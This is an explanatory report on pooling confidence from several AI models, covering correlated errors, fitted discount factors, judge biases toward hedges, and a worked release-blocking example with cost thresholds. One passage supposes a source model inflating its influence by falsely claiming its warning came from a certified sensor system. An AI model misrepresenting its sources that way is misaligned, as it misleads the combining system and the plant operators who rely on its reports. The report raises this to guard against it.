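Choosing models from different developers reduces correlated errors less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised the rate of identical wrong answers by 2 percentage points on one leaderboard and 7 on the other, after accounting for accuracy and other features. Chen tested 15 models on several subjects and found an average error correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.46 between them.

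Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge true and false claims, and used a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal states, to read each verdict. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

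Under their formula, two models from one family that each accept 20% of false claims and have an error correlation of 0.36 jointly accept 9.8% of false claims. Replacing one with a model from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26. But if the new model accepts 26% of false claims, its lower accuracy cancels the benefit of the lower correlation, and the joint rate is still 9.8%.

The plant can detect some shared errors without knowing the truth. It could ask both models, in separate queries, whether "Pump 4 has a fault" and "Pump 4 has no fault" are true. If both models accept both statements, they must both be wrong about the same one. When Gorbett and colleagues applied this check to models' written verdicts, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the check alone proved that at least 11% were. The check can't detect a shared error when both models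 accept the false statement and reject the true one.

### Fitting a discount factor

In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) measured how much to discount the combined evidence of two models that debate each other. They formed 30 pairs from 14 open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using six pairs for each of five benchmarks. The benchmarks covered yes-or-no reading questions, college-level science, hate speech, and, in two cases, identifying the stance of a text's author.

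They ran every pair with two kinds of confidence. One was a token-based score, averaged over the length of the answer and corrected for how probable the answer is without the question. The other was a stated score from 0 to 10, averaged over three requests. The procedure has four steps:

1. Each agent answers the question and explains its reasoning. It then reads the other's answer and explanation and answers again.
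2. Beta calibration, fitted on separate cases, turns each agent's confidence before and after the debate into a probability that its answer is right.
3. A gate decides which answer to keep for each agent. The answer from after the debate replaces the first one only if it raises the agent's log-odds by more than a fitted threshold.
4. The system combines the two remaining answers and their probabilities.

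If ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-odds of those probabilities and σ converts log-odds back into a probability, the combined confidence is

- σ(w(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂)) if the agents agree
- σ(w|ℓ₁ − ℓ₂|) if they disagree, in which case the system picks the more confident agent's answer

Here w is the discount factor, and w = 1 treats the agents as independent. For a yes-or-no question, this is the discounted addition of evidence with a base rate of 0.5.

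The disagreement formula assumes that exactly one of the two agents is right. With three or more possible answers, both may be wrong, so the formula can make the chosen answer look too certain.

| Remaining reports | w = 1 | w = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9, same answer | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 and 0.7, same answer | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 and 0.7, different answers | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 and 0.5, same answer | 0.90 | 0.81 |

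In the last row, a neutral second report lowers the confidence from 0.90 to 0.81. This makes sense if the second agent saw much of the same evidence and remained undecided. If that agent knew nothing about the question, the system should have kept the 0.90, but a single discount can't distinguish these cases.

Elahi and colleagues fitted w for each of the 30 pairs, using both kinds of confidence and two versions of the method, for 120 settings in all. The best w was below 1 in 118 of them, with a median of 0.65. The next table averages the main version's results over the five benchmarks. The bottom row is for the better agent's answer after the debate, with that agent's own calibrated confidence.

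| Confidence | ECE, token-based | ECE, stated | Brier, token-based | Brier, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined, w = 1 | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.215 | 0.213 |
| Combined, fitted w | 0.055 | 0.063 | 0.206 | 0.202 |
| One agent after the debate | 0.029 | 0.034 | 0.221 | 0.214 |

The discount nearly halved the calibration error, although one agent's calibrated confidence still had a smaller error. The combined confidence had the better Brier score because it better separated right answers from wrong ones. Calibration remained worst on the science questions, perhaps because there were only 195 cases to fit on.

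### Why the discount barely changes the ranking

Multiplying every answer's combined log-odds by the same positive w keeps the answers in the same order, as does temperature scaling with T = 1/w. With w = 0.65, for example, log-odds of 3 and 2 become 1.95 and 1.3.

Elahi and colleagues measured ranking by the average accuracy of the answers that remain as the system discards more of the least confident ones. In the main version, the discount changed this measure by at most 0.0015. The other version uses a one-sided debate when one agent starts out much more confident, and sometimes reports a single agent's confidence without combining it. The discount doesn't apply to those reports, so it can change their rank relative to the others.

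A plant that always inspects the ten pumps most likely to be faulty would inspect the same ones with or without the discount. The discount matters if the plant instead stops every pump with a fault probability above 0.85. If two models report 0.8 and 0.7 for a pump, the plant would stop it without the discount (w = 1) but not with it (w = 0.65).

If some pumps have two reports and others have three, each group needs its own discount. Using different discounts can change how pumps in one group rank against those in the other.

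### What the fitted value measures

In the approximate discount formula, 0.65 corresponds to an overlap of 0.54 between the two agents' evidence. Elahi and colleagues attribute the need for a discount to the debate, which makes the agents' reports dependent. The debate is probably only part of the explanation, since the judges in Kohli's panel study never saw each other's votes and still made many of the same mistakes. The gate may also contribute, because it favours answers whose confidence rose, including those whose confidence rose too far. The fitted w corrects for all these effects together, so it does not measure shared evidence alone.

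The debate may not help enough to justify running it. Combining the agents' first answers, without a debate or a gate, ranked answers almost as well as the full method when confidence came from token probabilities. The median difference was 0.08 percentage points and could be due to chance. When the agents stated their confidence, the full method was ahead by 0.45 points. A plant could therefore collect its models' reports separately, which would also prevent them from copying each other.

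The value 0.65 is at most a starting point for other systems. The experiment used two agents, one round of debate and fairly small open models. Both agents in each run reported confidence in the same format, so the right discount for combining a stated percentage from one model with a token probability from another is unknown.

### Tracking confidence through an exchange

The UMAS method (Li, Duan et al., 2026) uses every response in a multi-agent exchange instead of only the final answers. It needs token probabilities, but no labelled cases or extra queries.

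Each response starts with a score c, the logarithm of its probability, which is always negative and is closer to zero for a more probable response. When an agent revises its answer after reading a peer's, UMAS compares their running scores from the previous round and calculates a trust weight:

t = 1 − σ((c_peer − c_own)/c_own)

When there are several peers, it averages the σ terms. The agent's new running score is (1 − t) times its old score plus t times the score of its revised response.

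For example, if an agent has a running score of −20, its revised response scores −12, and its peer's score was −10, then t is 0.62 and the new running score is −15.0. If the peer's score was −40 instead, t is 0.27 and the new running score is −17.8. A revision therefore raises the agent's confidence less when its peer was unsure. UMAS then averages the running scores of all agents over all rounds.

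Li and colleagues tested the method with two types of multi-agent system on five benchmarks. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Score | Llama 4 Scout | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the final answer | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Best existing method on average | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Simple average over all responses | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| UMAS | 0.75 | 0.74 |

More than half of the improvement over existing methods came from averaging over the whole exchange, and the rest from the trust weights. UMAS produces a ranking score, so the plant would need a calibrator to turn it into a probability. The score also can't distinguish a justified consensus from a shared mistake, because it will be high if every agent assigns a high probability to the same wrong answer.

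### Choosing which models to include

*Simple Yet Effective* (Kruse, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) describes MUSE, a method that selects a subset of models for each question. MUSE samples ten yes-or-no answers from each model and uses the share of "yes" answers as that model's probability. One version starts with the most confident model and adds others in order of confidence, stopping when disagreement within the group rises by more than a set tolerance. It then averages the group's probabilities.

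MUSE selects models partly because they agree, and they may agree because they share an error.

On a set of questions about common misconceptions, the best MUSE variants had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.63 for sampled answers from the 32-billion-parameter model in the pool. But that model had a calibration error of 0.19, while no MUSE variant got below 0.38. On predictions of whether patients would stay in hospital for at least seven days, a plain average of the models had a calibration error of 0.03, compared with about 0.35 for the MUSE variants. Kruse and colleagues tested only four open models on yes-or-no tasks, and used each model's sampling shares without calibrating them first.

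*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* chooses the group of models whose answers together carry the most information about the correct one. An accurate model adds little if it repeats what the others already provide, so a weaker model that detects different faults may add more. This method addresses shared errors directly, but it needs labelled cases to estimate the information.

### Tests with mixed formats

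No published experiment appears to have pooled hedges, token probabilities and prediction intervals from different models. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) fits linear and log-odds pools to forecasts from several language models, but every forecast is a numerical probability. Terranova and colleagues compared four confidence formats from the same models but did not pool them.

The closest tests combine several formats from a single model. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) converts a model's token probability, its stated confidence and a consensus score into log-odds and combines them with a logistic regression. The regression also uses the gap between the top two answers and the spread of the distribution. Its weights can't be negative, so higher confidence in any format never lowers the result. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* fits a more flexible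 model that combines several confidence scores with the length of the student's answer and a measure of how varied the answers are, then calibrates the output with Platt scaling.

Ding averaged the ranks of three scores from GPT-4.1-mini on 50 science questions: sampling agreement, stated confidence and the probability the model assigned to "true". The combination had a calibration error of 0.13, compared with 0.30 or more for each score alone, but it ranked answers no better than sampling agreement did. The low calibration error may be partly a coincidence, because ranks scaled from 0 to 1 average about 0.5 and the model was right about half the time.

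These tests show ways to put different formats on one scale, but they can't show how much two models' errors overlap when one gives a hedge and the other an interval. Using different formats might make the models' reporting errors less alike, but it would not remove a mistake that both models learned from the same maintenance guide. A plant that mixes formats should therefore fit the discount on its own past cases, using the same combination of models and formats.

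A direct test would need cases with a measured quantity and a threshold, such as a bearing temperature and 85 °C, so that all three formats could describe the same event. If each of three models reported in all three formats, there would be 27 ways to take one report from each model. Three of these would use a single format, and six would use three different ones. Comparing the discounts fitted to these two groups would show whether a discount from single-format data also works for mixed reports.

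## When a person or a language model does the combining

In many pipelines, a human reviewer or another language model reads the reports as text and forms an overall judgement without using a pooling formula. If two models each call a fault in pump 4 "likely", the reviewer might conclude that it is likely or that it is very likely. In experiments, people's conclusions depended partly on whether the forecasts used words or numbers.

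### Averaging numbers and counting words

In eight studies with 7,334 participants, Mislavsky and Gaertig (*Combining Probability Forecasts*, 2022) found that people tend to average numerical forecasts but are more likely to "count" verbal ones, meaning that their own estimate is closer to certainty than any single adviser's.

In one study, participants read two fictional financial advisers' forecasts of whether a stock would rise within a year, then gave their own on a ten-step scale. When both advisers wrote "rather likely" (step 7), more than 29% of participants chose 8, 9 or 10, according to a summary by the business school Chicago Booth. Among participants who saw numerical forecasts, slightly more than 10% went beyond the advisers. Those who read words were about three times as likely to do so, though about 70% of them did not.

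The effect also appeared with real baseball games, with money at stake, and when participants saw the forecasts one after the other. Two forecasts of "unlikely" pushed estimates down in the same way. In *How to Combine Experts' Predictions?*, an account of the working paper, Dinerstein mentions that the effect seemed to grow with the number of advisers, up to about five. This could be a problem for panels of AI models, because five models whose errors correlate as strongly as in Kohli's panel study are worth only about two independent votes.

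Mislavsky and Gaertig tested several explanations. People might assume that advisers who use words have different information, or they might treat words as opinions and numbers as facts. Neither explanation got strong support.

### The direction of a phrase

*Combining verbal forecasts* (Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre, 2022) proposes another explanation. Phrases such as "likely" and "there is a chance" draw attention to the possibility that an event will happen, while phrases such as "unlikely" and "not certain" draw attention to the possibility that it won't. Two phrases that draw attention to the same possibility reinforce each other, whatever probability they express.

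Mislavsky and Gaertig had also considered direction. They told participants that a numerical forecast above 50% was a "good sign", to see whether this would make people count numerical forecasts. Teigen and colleagues object that direction is different from whether an event is good or bad. "There is a chance that you will lose" points towards losing, even though losing is bad.

The original phrases could not separate direction from probability, because "rather likely" is positive and high, while "rather unlikely" is negative and low. So Teigen and colleagues added a positive phrase with a fairly low perceived probability and a negative phrase with a higher one. In their first study, 597 people rated a stock's chances from 1 to 10 after one analyst's forecast, and again after a second analyst repeated it.

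| Forecast | Perceived probability | Rating after one | Rating after two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rather likely" | 68% | 7.03 | 8.04 | +1.01 |
| "A chance" | 42% | 5.91 | 6.77 | +0.86 |
| "Not completely certain" | 52% | 5.49 | 4.97 | −0.52 |
| "Rather unlikely" | 27% | 4.15 | 3.49 | −0.66 |
| 60–70% | – | 6.71 | 7.21 | +0.50 |
| 30–40% | – | 4.77 | 5.32 | +0.55 |

Repeating "a chance" raised the ratings and repeating "not completely certain" lowered them, although people gave "a chance" the lower probability when they saw the phrases without context. Nobody who first rated "a chance" at 5 or below went lower after the second forecast. This suggests that the ratings didn't rise only because participants treated "a chance" as a high probability in this scenario, as one could argue from its average first rating, which was slightly above the middle of the scale.

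Numerical forecasts also reinforced each other here, an effect that Mislavsky and Gaertig had not consistently found. Even repeating a forecast of 30–40% made the rise seem more likely. Participants mostly felt that the numbers, too, pointed towards a rise, perhaps because the sentence was about the stock going up.

Another study, with 920 people, used pairs of different forecasts. One group judged each forecast separately, and another gave a single estimate based on both. For "a chance" and "rather likely", the separate estimates averaged 50.3% and the combined estimate was 54.3%. For "rather unlikely" and "not completely certain", the separate estimates averaged 39.6% and the combined estimate was 33.2%. Both combined estimates lay between the two separate ones, so the direction of the phrases only shifted them away from the average.

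Participants also tended to see two analysts as agreeing if their phrases pointed the same way, but as disagreeing if one gave 30–40% and the other 60–70%. A reviewer could therefore overlook a conflict between a model that reports "a chance" of a fault and one that reports that a fault is "rather likely".

### Whether people notice shared evidence

Counting is reasonable if the advisers have separate evidence, but earlier research mostly found that people don't check whether they do. *Combining Forecasts From Advisors* (Strueder and Windschitl, 2024) tested whether people would do better if the difference between separate and shared evidence was obvious.

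The participants estimated a tennis doubles team's chances of winning, based on forecasts from two scouts. The organisers had paired the players at random, so one player's skill gave no information about the other's. In some trials each scout had watched a different player, and in others both scouts had watched both players. Participants gave an estimate on a nine-point scale after the first forecast and again after the second.

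In the first experiment, which had 241 participants and identical forecasts from both scouts, people moved towards certainty by an average of 0.38 points when the scouts had separate evidence and 0.22 when they had the same evidence. They moved by 0.45 points with verbal forecasts and 0.15 with numerical ones, so format made a larger difference than whether the scouts shared evidence. Sharing evidence had about the same effect in both formats. Strueder and Windschitl had not expected this, because they had thought that numbers might lead people to average automatically.

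A second experiment with 238 people used forecasts one step apart, such as 70% and 80%. Both effects remained, at 0.14 points for evidence and 0.20 for format, but the order of the forecasts mattered much more. People moved further towards certainty when the more extreme forecast came second. The effect of separate evidence was weaker for forecasts below the midpoint.

These results suggest that reviewers can allow for overlap in two models' evidence if the pipeline shows it clearly. It might help to include a statement such as "Both models had the maintenance log, and neither had the vibration data." It is less clear whether reviewers could do this with many models, or with evidence that only partly overlaps.

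### When adding up is the better inference

As with the pooling rules, adding up suits independent evidence and averaging suits shared evidence. So when two sources are independent, a reviewer who turns two "likely" reports into "very likely" is roughly right, and one who averages two reports of 70% is too cautious. The reviewer can't tell from a report's format whether the evidence is independent or shared.

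People who combine reports by intuition can move the probability in the wrong direction, as well as by the wrong amount, if they overlook the base rate. Suppose only 5% of pumps are faulty and two models each call a fault "unlikely", which, based on their past reports, corresponds to a probability of 0.2. Each report has raised the odds of a fault from 1:19 to 1:4. If the models' evidence is independent, the pooled odds are (0.25 × 0.25)/(1/19) = 1.19, a probability of 0.54. A fault is then more likely than not, but a reader who sees "unlikely" twice would tend to estimate a probability below 0.2.

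When two hedges appear in a single statement, such as "a fault is likely, but the readings may be normal", readers tend to average them rather than count them, which is why Duan and colleagues averaged hedge scores in VOCAL. Averaging makes more sense in this case, since both hedges come from one source's judgement of the same evidence. But a summary that merges two models' reports into one sentence might lead readers to average hedges they would otherwise have counted, which could change their conclusion. None of these experiments tested such summaries.

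Even people who know which calculation to do are worse at it when the probabilities are expressed in words. *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers* reports four experiments in which participants averaged and multiplied sets of four probabilities. They were more accurate and more consistent with numbers than with words.

### Explanations that raise confidence

A model's report usually includes an explanation, which can also affect how much a reviewer trusts the report. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people who read the models' default explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the models' own confidence, people judged the answers' accuracy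 better.

Terranova and colleagues cite this work when they warn that fluent but miscalibrated wording can lead people to rely on a model too much. In a pipeline with several models, the one that writes the most could get more weight than its record justifies. Limiting all explanations to the same length would be an easy precaution, though it would not correct overconfident wording.

### How AI judges react to hedges

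If the reviewer is a language model, hedges can affect its verdict even when they contain no useful information. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this with a benchmark called EMBER. AI judges saw a question and a reference answer, and had to decide whether another model's answer was correct. The researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" or "I am confident that" to the model's answer without changing its content. Since the judges had the reference answer, the phrases should have made no difference.

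The table gives the percentage of correct GPT-4 answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | No added phrase | Confident phrase | Uncertain phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 |

Uncertain phrases also made most judges reject more of the wrong answers. GPT-4o, for example, rejected 88.6% of wrong answers that included an uncertain phrase and 82.1% of those that didn't. The judges seem to have treated doubt as a sign of error instead of relying on the reference answer. Larger models were generally less affected, but GPT-4o did much worse than GPT-4 Turbo on this task.

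Nine people judged a sample of 100 answers, three for each version. Their accuracy was 87.3% with no added phrase, 87.3% with confident phrases and 87.0% with uncertain ones. These participants could compare each answer with the reference answer, whereas a plant's reviewer doesn't yet know whether the pump is faulty, so the result does not mean that people ignore hedges in general.

The bias can reverse a comparison between models. Llama 3 70B, acting as the judge, chose a stronger GPT model's answers over a weaker one's 58.6% of the time. This fell to 22.8% after the researchers added uncertain phrases to the stronger model's answers. Changing the judge's prompt only partly corrected the bias. A pipeline that lets such a judge choose between reports would favour models that never express doubt.

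All five judges date from 2024 or earlier, and the evidence on newer ones is less direct. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases, apparently including a preference for assertive wording. Most judges showed several severe biases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025, was still highly susceptible to some. *JudgeProfile* (2026) measured how well various features of a response predict a judge's preferences. Assertiveness predicted them with 64.9% accuracy and hedging with 54.3%, where chance is presumably 50%. Judges tended to prefer responses with more of either feature, so these comparisons showed no general penalty for hedging. But the hedged responses may also have been more detailed, and judges liked detail. EMBER avoids that problem by changing only the added phrase.

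### Language models as combiners

No published test appears to show whether language models average numerical probabilities and count verbal ones, as people do. Related experiments have studied how models handle advice and repeated evidence.

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) used artificial cases in which the correct probability is known exactly. Two sources each produced three reports about a yes-or-no fact, and the researchers varied how strongly the reports from one source depended on each other. They gave 2,976 cases to four configurations of commercial models. In some conditions, the prompt grouped the reports by source or told the model to count each source only once.

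Counting each source once is not always correct. By the formula Kohli used for panels of models, three reports whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.5 independent ones. Counting all three gives them twice their proper weight, and counting only one gives them two-thirds of it. A model can follow the instruction and still give a worse probability, so the study measures compliance and accuracy separately.

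*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models were sensitive to at least some forms of dependence between sources. But the models adopted a source's errors more often when the errors matched an answer they already found plausible. If the combining model learned from the same wrong maintenance guide as the models it reviews, it may be especially likely to accept their mistake.

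The models also weighted evidence according to its claimed source, even when nothing confirmed the claim. So a source model might gain influence by writing that its warning came from the plant's certified sensor system. The plant should attach the source and the source's record to each warning through software that the source models can't write to.

Another study, *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), asked models two-choice questions about latitude, then gave them advice from another model with a stated accuracy. It compared their changes in confidence with those of an ideal reasoner. Suppose a model gives a fault a probability of 0.7 and an independent adviser is right 80% of the time. An ideal reasoner would raise the probability to 0.90 if the adviser agrees and lower it to 0.37 if the adviser disagrees. The models in the study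 were too confident in their initial choices and lost too much confidence when the advice opposed them. A combining model that has already given its own answer may therefore change its confidence by the wrong amount, whether the other models agree or disagree with it.

Supplying well-calibrated numbers may not be enough either. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) has debating models attach a score from 0 to 10 to each answer. Because models may ignore each other's scores or respond badly to them, it uses reinforcement learning to train stating calibrated confidence and using other models' confidence as separate skills.

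When a language model is the reviewer, pooling the reports in ordinary code is safer. The model can then look for reasons to distrust the result, such as a report about a different pump or two reports based on the same log. If the pipeline has already converted each hedge into a calibrated probability, the model should not lower the result again because a report sounded unsure.

### What the reviewer should see

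A human reviewer needs the original wording, the calibrated probability and the source's record, along with a note of what evidence each source used. For two reports on whether pump 4 has a fault, this might look as follows:

| Original report | Calibrated probability | Record | Evidence used |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A fault is likely unless the sensor was replaced" | 0.56 | Faults followed 55 of 100 "likely" warnings | Maintenance log |
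| "There is a fault (90%)" | 0.70 | Faults followed 70 of 100 such reports | Vibration data |

The calibrated probability removes the direction of the phrase and gives the reviewer a number to calculate with, but the conversion loses the condition in the first report. A reviewer who knows that a technician replaced the sensor yesterday would see from the original wording that the 0.56 may not apply.

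The record shows how far to trust the conversion and why "likely", which most people read as about 75%, has a value of only 0.56. Without that explanation, a reviewer might assume the software had made an error and go back to the word's usual meaning.

The last column helps the reviewer decide whether to treat the sources as reinforcing each other. The plant should also show the base rate and the pooled probability, since reviewers are unlikely to combine the rows correctly in their heads. If a reviewer changes the pooled probability, the system should save both numbers and the reason. Once the outcomes are known, the plant can compare the Brier scores of the pooled and revised probabilities to see whether the reviewers' changes improve the forecasts.

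## Three reports carried through to one decision

The following case is invented. A team uses three AI models to check software changes before release. The target event is that a change pushes peak response time above 200 ms, where the peak is the highest one-minute average in the first 24 hours. About half of the changes in the team's records did this. For the latest change, the models report the following:

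- Model A writes that a slowdown is "likely".
- Model B answers "yes" with a token probability of 0.90.
- Model C gives a 90% prediction interval of 150 to 230 ms for the peak.

### From three reports to one probability

Slowdowns followed 26 of Model A's 40 earlier "likely" warnings. Because 70% of all its warnings were right, the team starts from a Beta(7, 3) distribution, which gives that rate the weight of ten cases. The probability of a slowdown after a "likely" warning is then (7 + 26)/(10 + 40) = 0.66.

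Model B is overconfident, and a temperature of 2 fits its past cases best. This halves its log-odds from 2.20 to 1.10, a probability of 0.75.

Model C's 90% intervals contained the true value only 60% of the time. If the true value falls above and below the intervals equally often, the endpoints are the 20th and 80th percentiles. A normal distribution with those percentiles has a standard deviation of 47.5 ms and gives a 0.42 probability of a peak above 200 ms. Without the correction, the probability would be 0.34.

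The pooling rules turn these three probabilities into four different answers. The 0.65 discount is the median Elahi and colleagues fitted for pairs of debating models.

| Rule | Probability of a slowdown |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.61 |
| Mean log-odds | 0.62 |
| Summed log-odds, discount of 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Summed log-odds, no discount | 0.81 |

### How a lower base rate can raise the result

The last two rows assume a base rate of 0.5. If only 20% of the changes in the records had been slow, and the three calibrated probabilities were still 0.66, 0.75 and 0.42, the undiscounted sum would rise from 0.81 to 0.985.

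This happens because the sum counts how far each report is from the base rate, which is now odds of 0.25 to 1. Model A's report multiplies those odds by 7.8, Model B's by 12 and Model C's by 2.9, so together the three reports raise the odds to about 67 to 1. Model C's 0.42 was weak evidence against a slowdown when the base rate was 0.5, but it now counts as evidence for one.

The result is very different if half the changes in the records were slow but only 20% of current changes are. The calibrated probabilities are then out of date, and the team has to lower them to 0.33, 0.43 and 0.15 before pooling, which gives an undiscounted sum of 0.51. Entering 0.2 as the base rate without lowering the probabilities first would give 0.985, so the team must know which base rate its calibrators reflect.

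### The threshold for blocking

Suppose blocking a good change causes a loss of 7 units, because it delays a security fix, and passing a bad one causes a loss of 3, because the team can quickly undo it. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the principle of choosing the option with the lowest expected loss. If p is the probability of a slowdown, the expected loss is 7(1 − p) for blocking and 3p for passing. Blocking has the lower expected loss when p is above 7/(7 + 3) = 0.7.

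| Rule | Probability | Cost of blocking | Cost of passing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.61 | 2.73 | 1.83 | Pass |
| Mean log-odds | 0.62 | 2.66 | 1.86 | Pass |
| Discounted sum | 0.72 | 1.96 | 2.16 | Block |
| Undiscounted sum | 0.81 | 1.33 | 2.43 | Block |

The choice of rule matters here only because the threshold lies between 0.61 and 0.81. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) points out that in fraud detection or medicine, a missed case usually costs far more than a false alarm. If the two costs in this case were reversed, the threshold would be 0.3 and all four rules would block the change.

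### When to ask a person

The team could also have an engineer test the change. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes C. K. Chow's 1970 rule of deferring a case when the best automatic decision has a higher expected cost than deferring. If a test costs 1 unit and always gives the right answer, it is worthwhile when both 3p and 7(1 − p) are above 1, which is when p is between 0.33 and 0.86. All four pooled probabilities fall in that range, so the team doesn't have to settle which pooling rule is right before asking for a test.

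Singh and colleagues add the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes to the cost of the review. If the engineer is wrong 10% of the time in either direction, a review costs 1 + 0.1 × [3p + 7(1 − p)] and is worthwhile only when p is between about 0.50 and 0.80. At 0.72, the review costs 1.41, compared with 1.96 for blocking the change automatically. At 0.81, blocking costs slightly less than a review.

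How well these limits work depends on how accurate the probabilities are. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The team could choose its limits for automatic blocking and passing by comparing total costs on past cases, then test them on different cases.

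Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, tested a similar system for content moderation. They used a regression to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct, based on its token probabilities, its stated confidence and any report that a case was inconclusive. For GPT-4o mini on a set of moderated texts, the system sent 148 of about 900 answers to people, compared with 331 for the best single token-based score, and caught nearly as many errors.

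The reported cost savings are less convincing. Bachar and colleagues report a total cost of $38 for the combined score, compared with $132 for the single score and $127 for trusting every answer. But their formula counts the saving from each caught error twice. Counting it once gives about $125 for the combined score and $225 for the single score, so the combined score did little better than trusting every answer. A review cost about 64% as much as an error, so it was worthwhile only for answers more than 64% likely to be wrong.

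### Disagreement as a reason for review

The three models' calibrated probabilities range from 0.42 to 0.75, and the pooling rules lead to different actions. Either kind of disagreement could trigger a review. To set the trigger, the team can check whether automatic decisions in past cases were wrong more often when the models' probabilities were further apart.

Disagreement between models can reveal confident errors. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) ran the first model's answer through a second model and measured how improbable each token was under the second model. This takes one pass and needs no labelled cases. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, this score predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the uncertainty in the first model's own token probabilities. It was better for 12 of 15 pairs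 of models.

The method did worse on trivia questions. When Qwen2.5-7B checked Llama-3-8B's answers to questions that came with a source text, the AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.89 for Llama's own token probabilities. All the models tested had at most 8 billion parameters. The team should still review some cases where its models agree, because the models may be making the same mistake.

Sometimes models disagree because the question is unclear. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models disagreed most when labeling texts that human annotators also disagreed about. If the team had not defined "peak response time", Model A might have taken it to mean the slowest single request and Model C a one-minute average, and more evidence about the change would not have resolved their disagreement.

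Bachar and colleagues let their models give two kinds of inconclusive answer, one for missing evidence and one for an unclear policy. They suggest sending the first kind to senior reviewers and using the second to improve the policy. Similarly, the software team could have an engineer run a load test when evidence is missing and have the check's owner rewrite the target event when that event is unclear.

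### Measuring accuracy at each level of deferral

To choose how many cases to review, the team needs to know how accurate the automatic decisions are at each possible threshold. *GLiDE* (2026) gives the two standard measures. If the system decides automatically only when its confidence is at least τ, then

coverage = (number of cases with confidence ≥ τ)/(number of all cases)

selective risk = (number of errors among those cases)/(number of those cases)

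Raising τ lowers coverage and should also lower the risk. Plotting one against the other for every τ gives a risk-coverage curve.

*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports such a curve for 1,218 test cases. The model was wrong on 7.3% of them. Among the 80% of answers with the highest confidence, 2.6% were wrong, and among the top 35% there were no errors. About a quarter of the other 20% were therefore wrong, so reviewing those answers would be worthwhile. The top 35% contained 427 cases, so their long-run error rate could still be about 0.7%.

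The selective risk leaves out the reviewers' mistakes. *READY or Not* (2026) treats human review as part of the system under evaluation and chooses the cheapest combination that meets a reliability target. If reviewers handled the 243 least confident cases in the example above and got 10% of them wrong, the combined error rate would be about 4.0%, compared with 2.1% if they made no mistakes.

A good risk-coverage curve depends on ranking cases well. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) argues that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for this. That holds when reviewing a fixed share of cases, but the cost-based thresholds of 0.50 and 0.80 require calibrated probabilities. The paper also warns that a curve that is good on average may still give poor coverage at a strict error limit.

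An overall error rate can also hide failures on rare cases. Singh and colleagues describe how a system can aim for 90% coverage, meaning that its set of possible answers contains the right one 90% of the time, yet reach 96% on common cases and less than 1% on rare ones. In their tests on 15 datasets, setting a separate limit for each class raised coverage of the rare class by 61.7 percentage points on average. If slow changes are rare, the team should report both its system's overall error rate and how many slow changes the system passes automatically.

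### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and recalculates the discounted sum, with the threshold still at 0.7 and no review.

| Change | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | Block |
| "Likely" counts as 0.75, the usual human reading | 0.77 | Block |
| "Likely" counts as 0.55, near the low end of what its record supports | 0.65 | Pass |
| Model B's raw 0.90 | 0.84 | Block |
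| Temperature of 3 for Model B | 0.67 | Pass |
| Model C's interval without the coverage correction | 0.67 | Pass |
| Student t distribution for Model C | 0.71 | Block |
| Discount of 0.48 | 0.67 | Pass |
| No discount | 0.81 | Block |
| Base rate of 0.2 in the records and now | 0.90 | Block |
| Base rate of 0.5 in the records but 0.2 now | 0.39 | Pass |

The result depends most on the base rate. Changing it from 0.5 to 0.2 moves the result to 0.90 or 0.39, depending on whether the calibrators already reflect the lower rate. The base rate is also one of the easiest assumptions to check, because the team only has to count how many recent changes were slow.

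The discount is harder to justify. Any value above 0.59 leads to blocking the change. The value of 0.65 comes from pairs of models, but by the approximate discount formula, the same overlap gives 0.48 for three models, which would reverse the decision. The team should fit the discount on past cases in which all three models reported.

The shape of Model C's distribution hardly matters, because 200 ms is close to the middle of its interval.

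If the loss from blocking a good change were 8 units instead of 7, the threshold would be 0.73 and the discounted sum would also lead to passing the change. Since so many reasonable assumptions reverse the decision, a review is a better choice than a more precise calculation with the same data.

### What to log

The log should contain enough information to recompute the 0.72 without querying the models again, since a model may answer differently the second time or may no longer be available.

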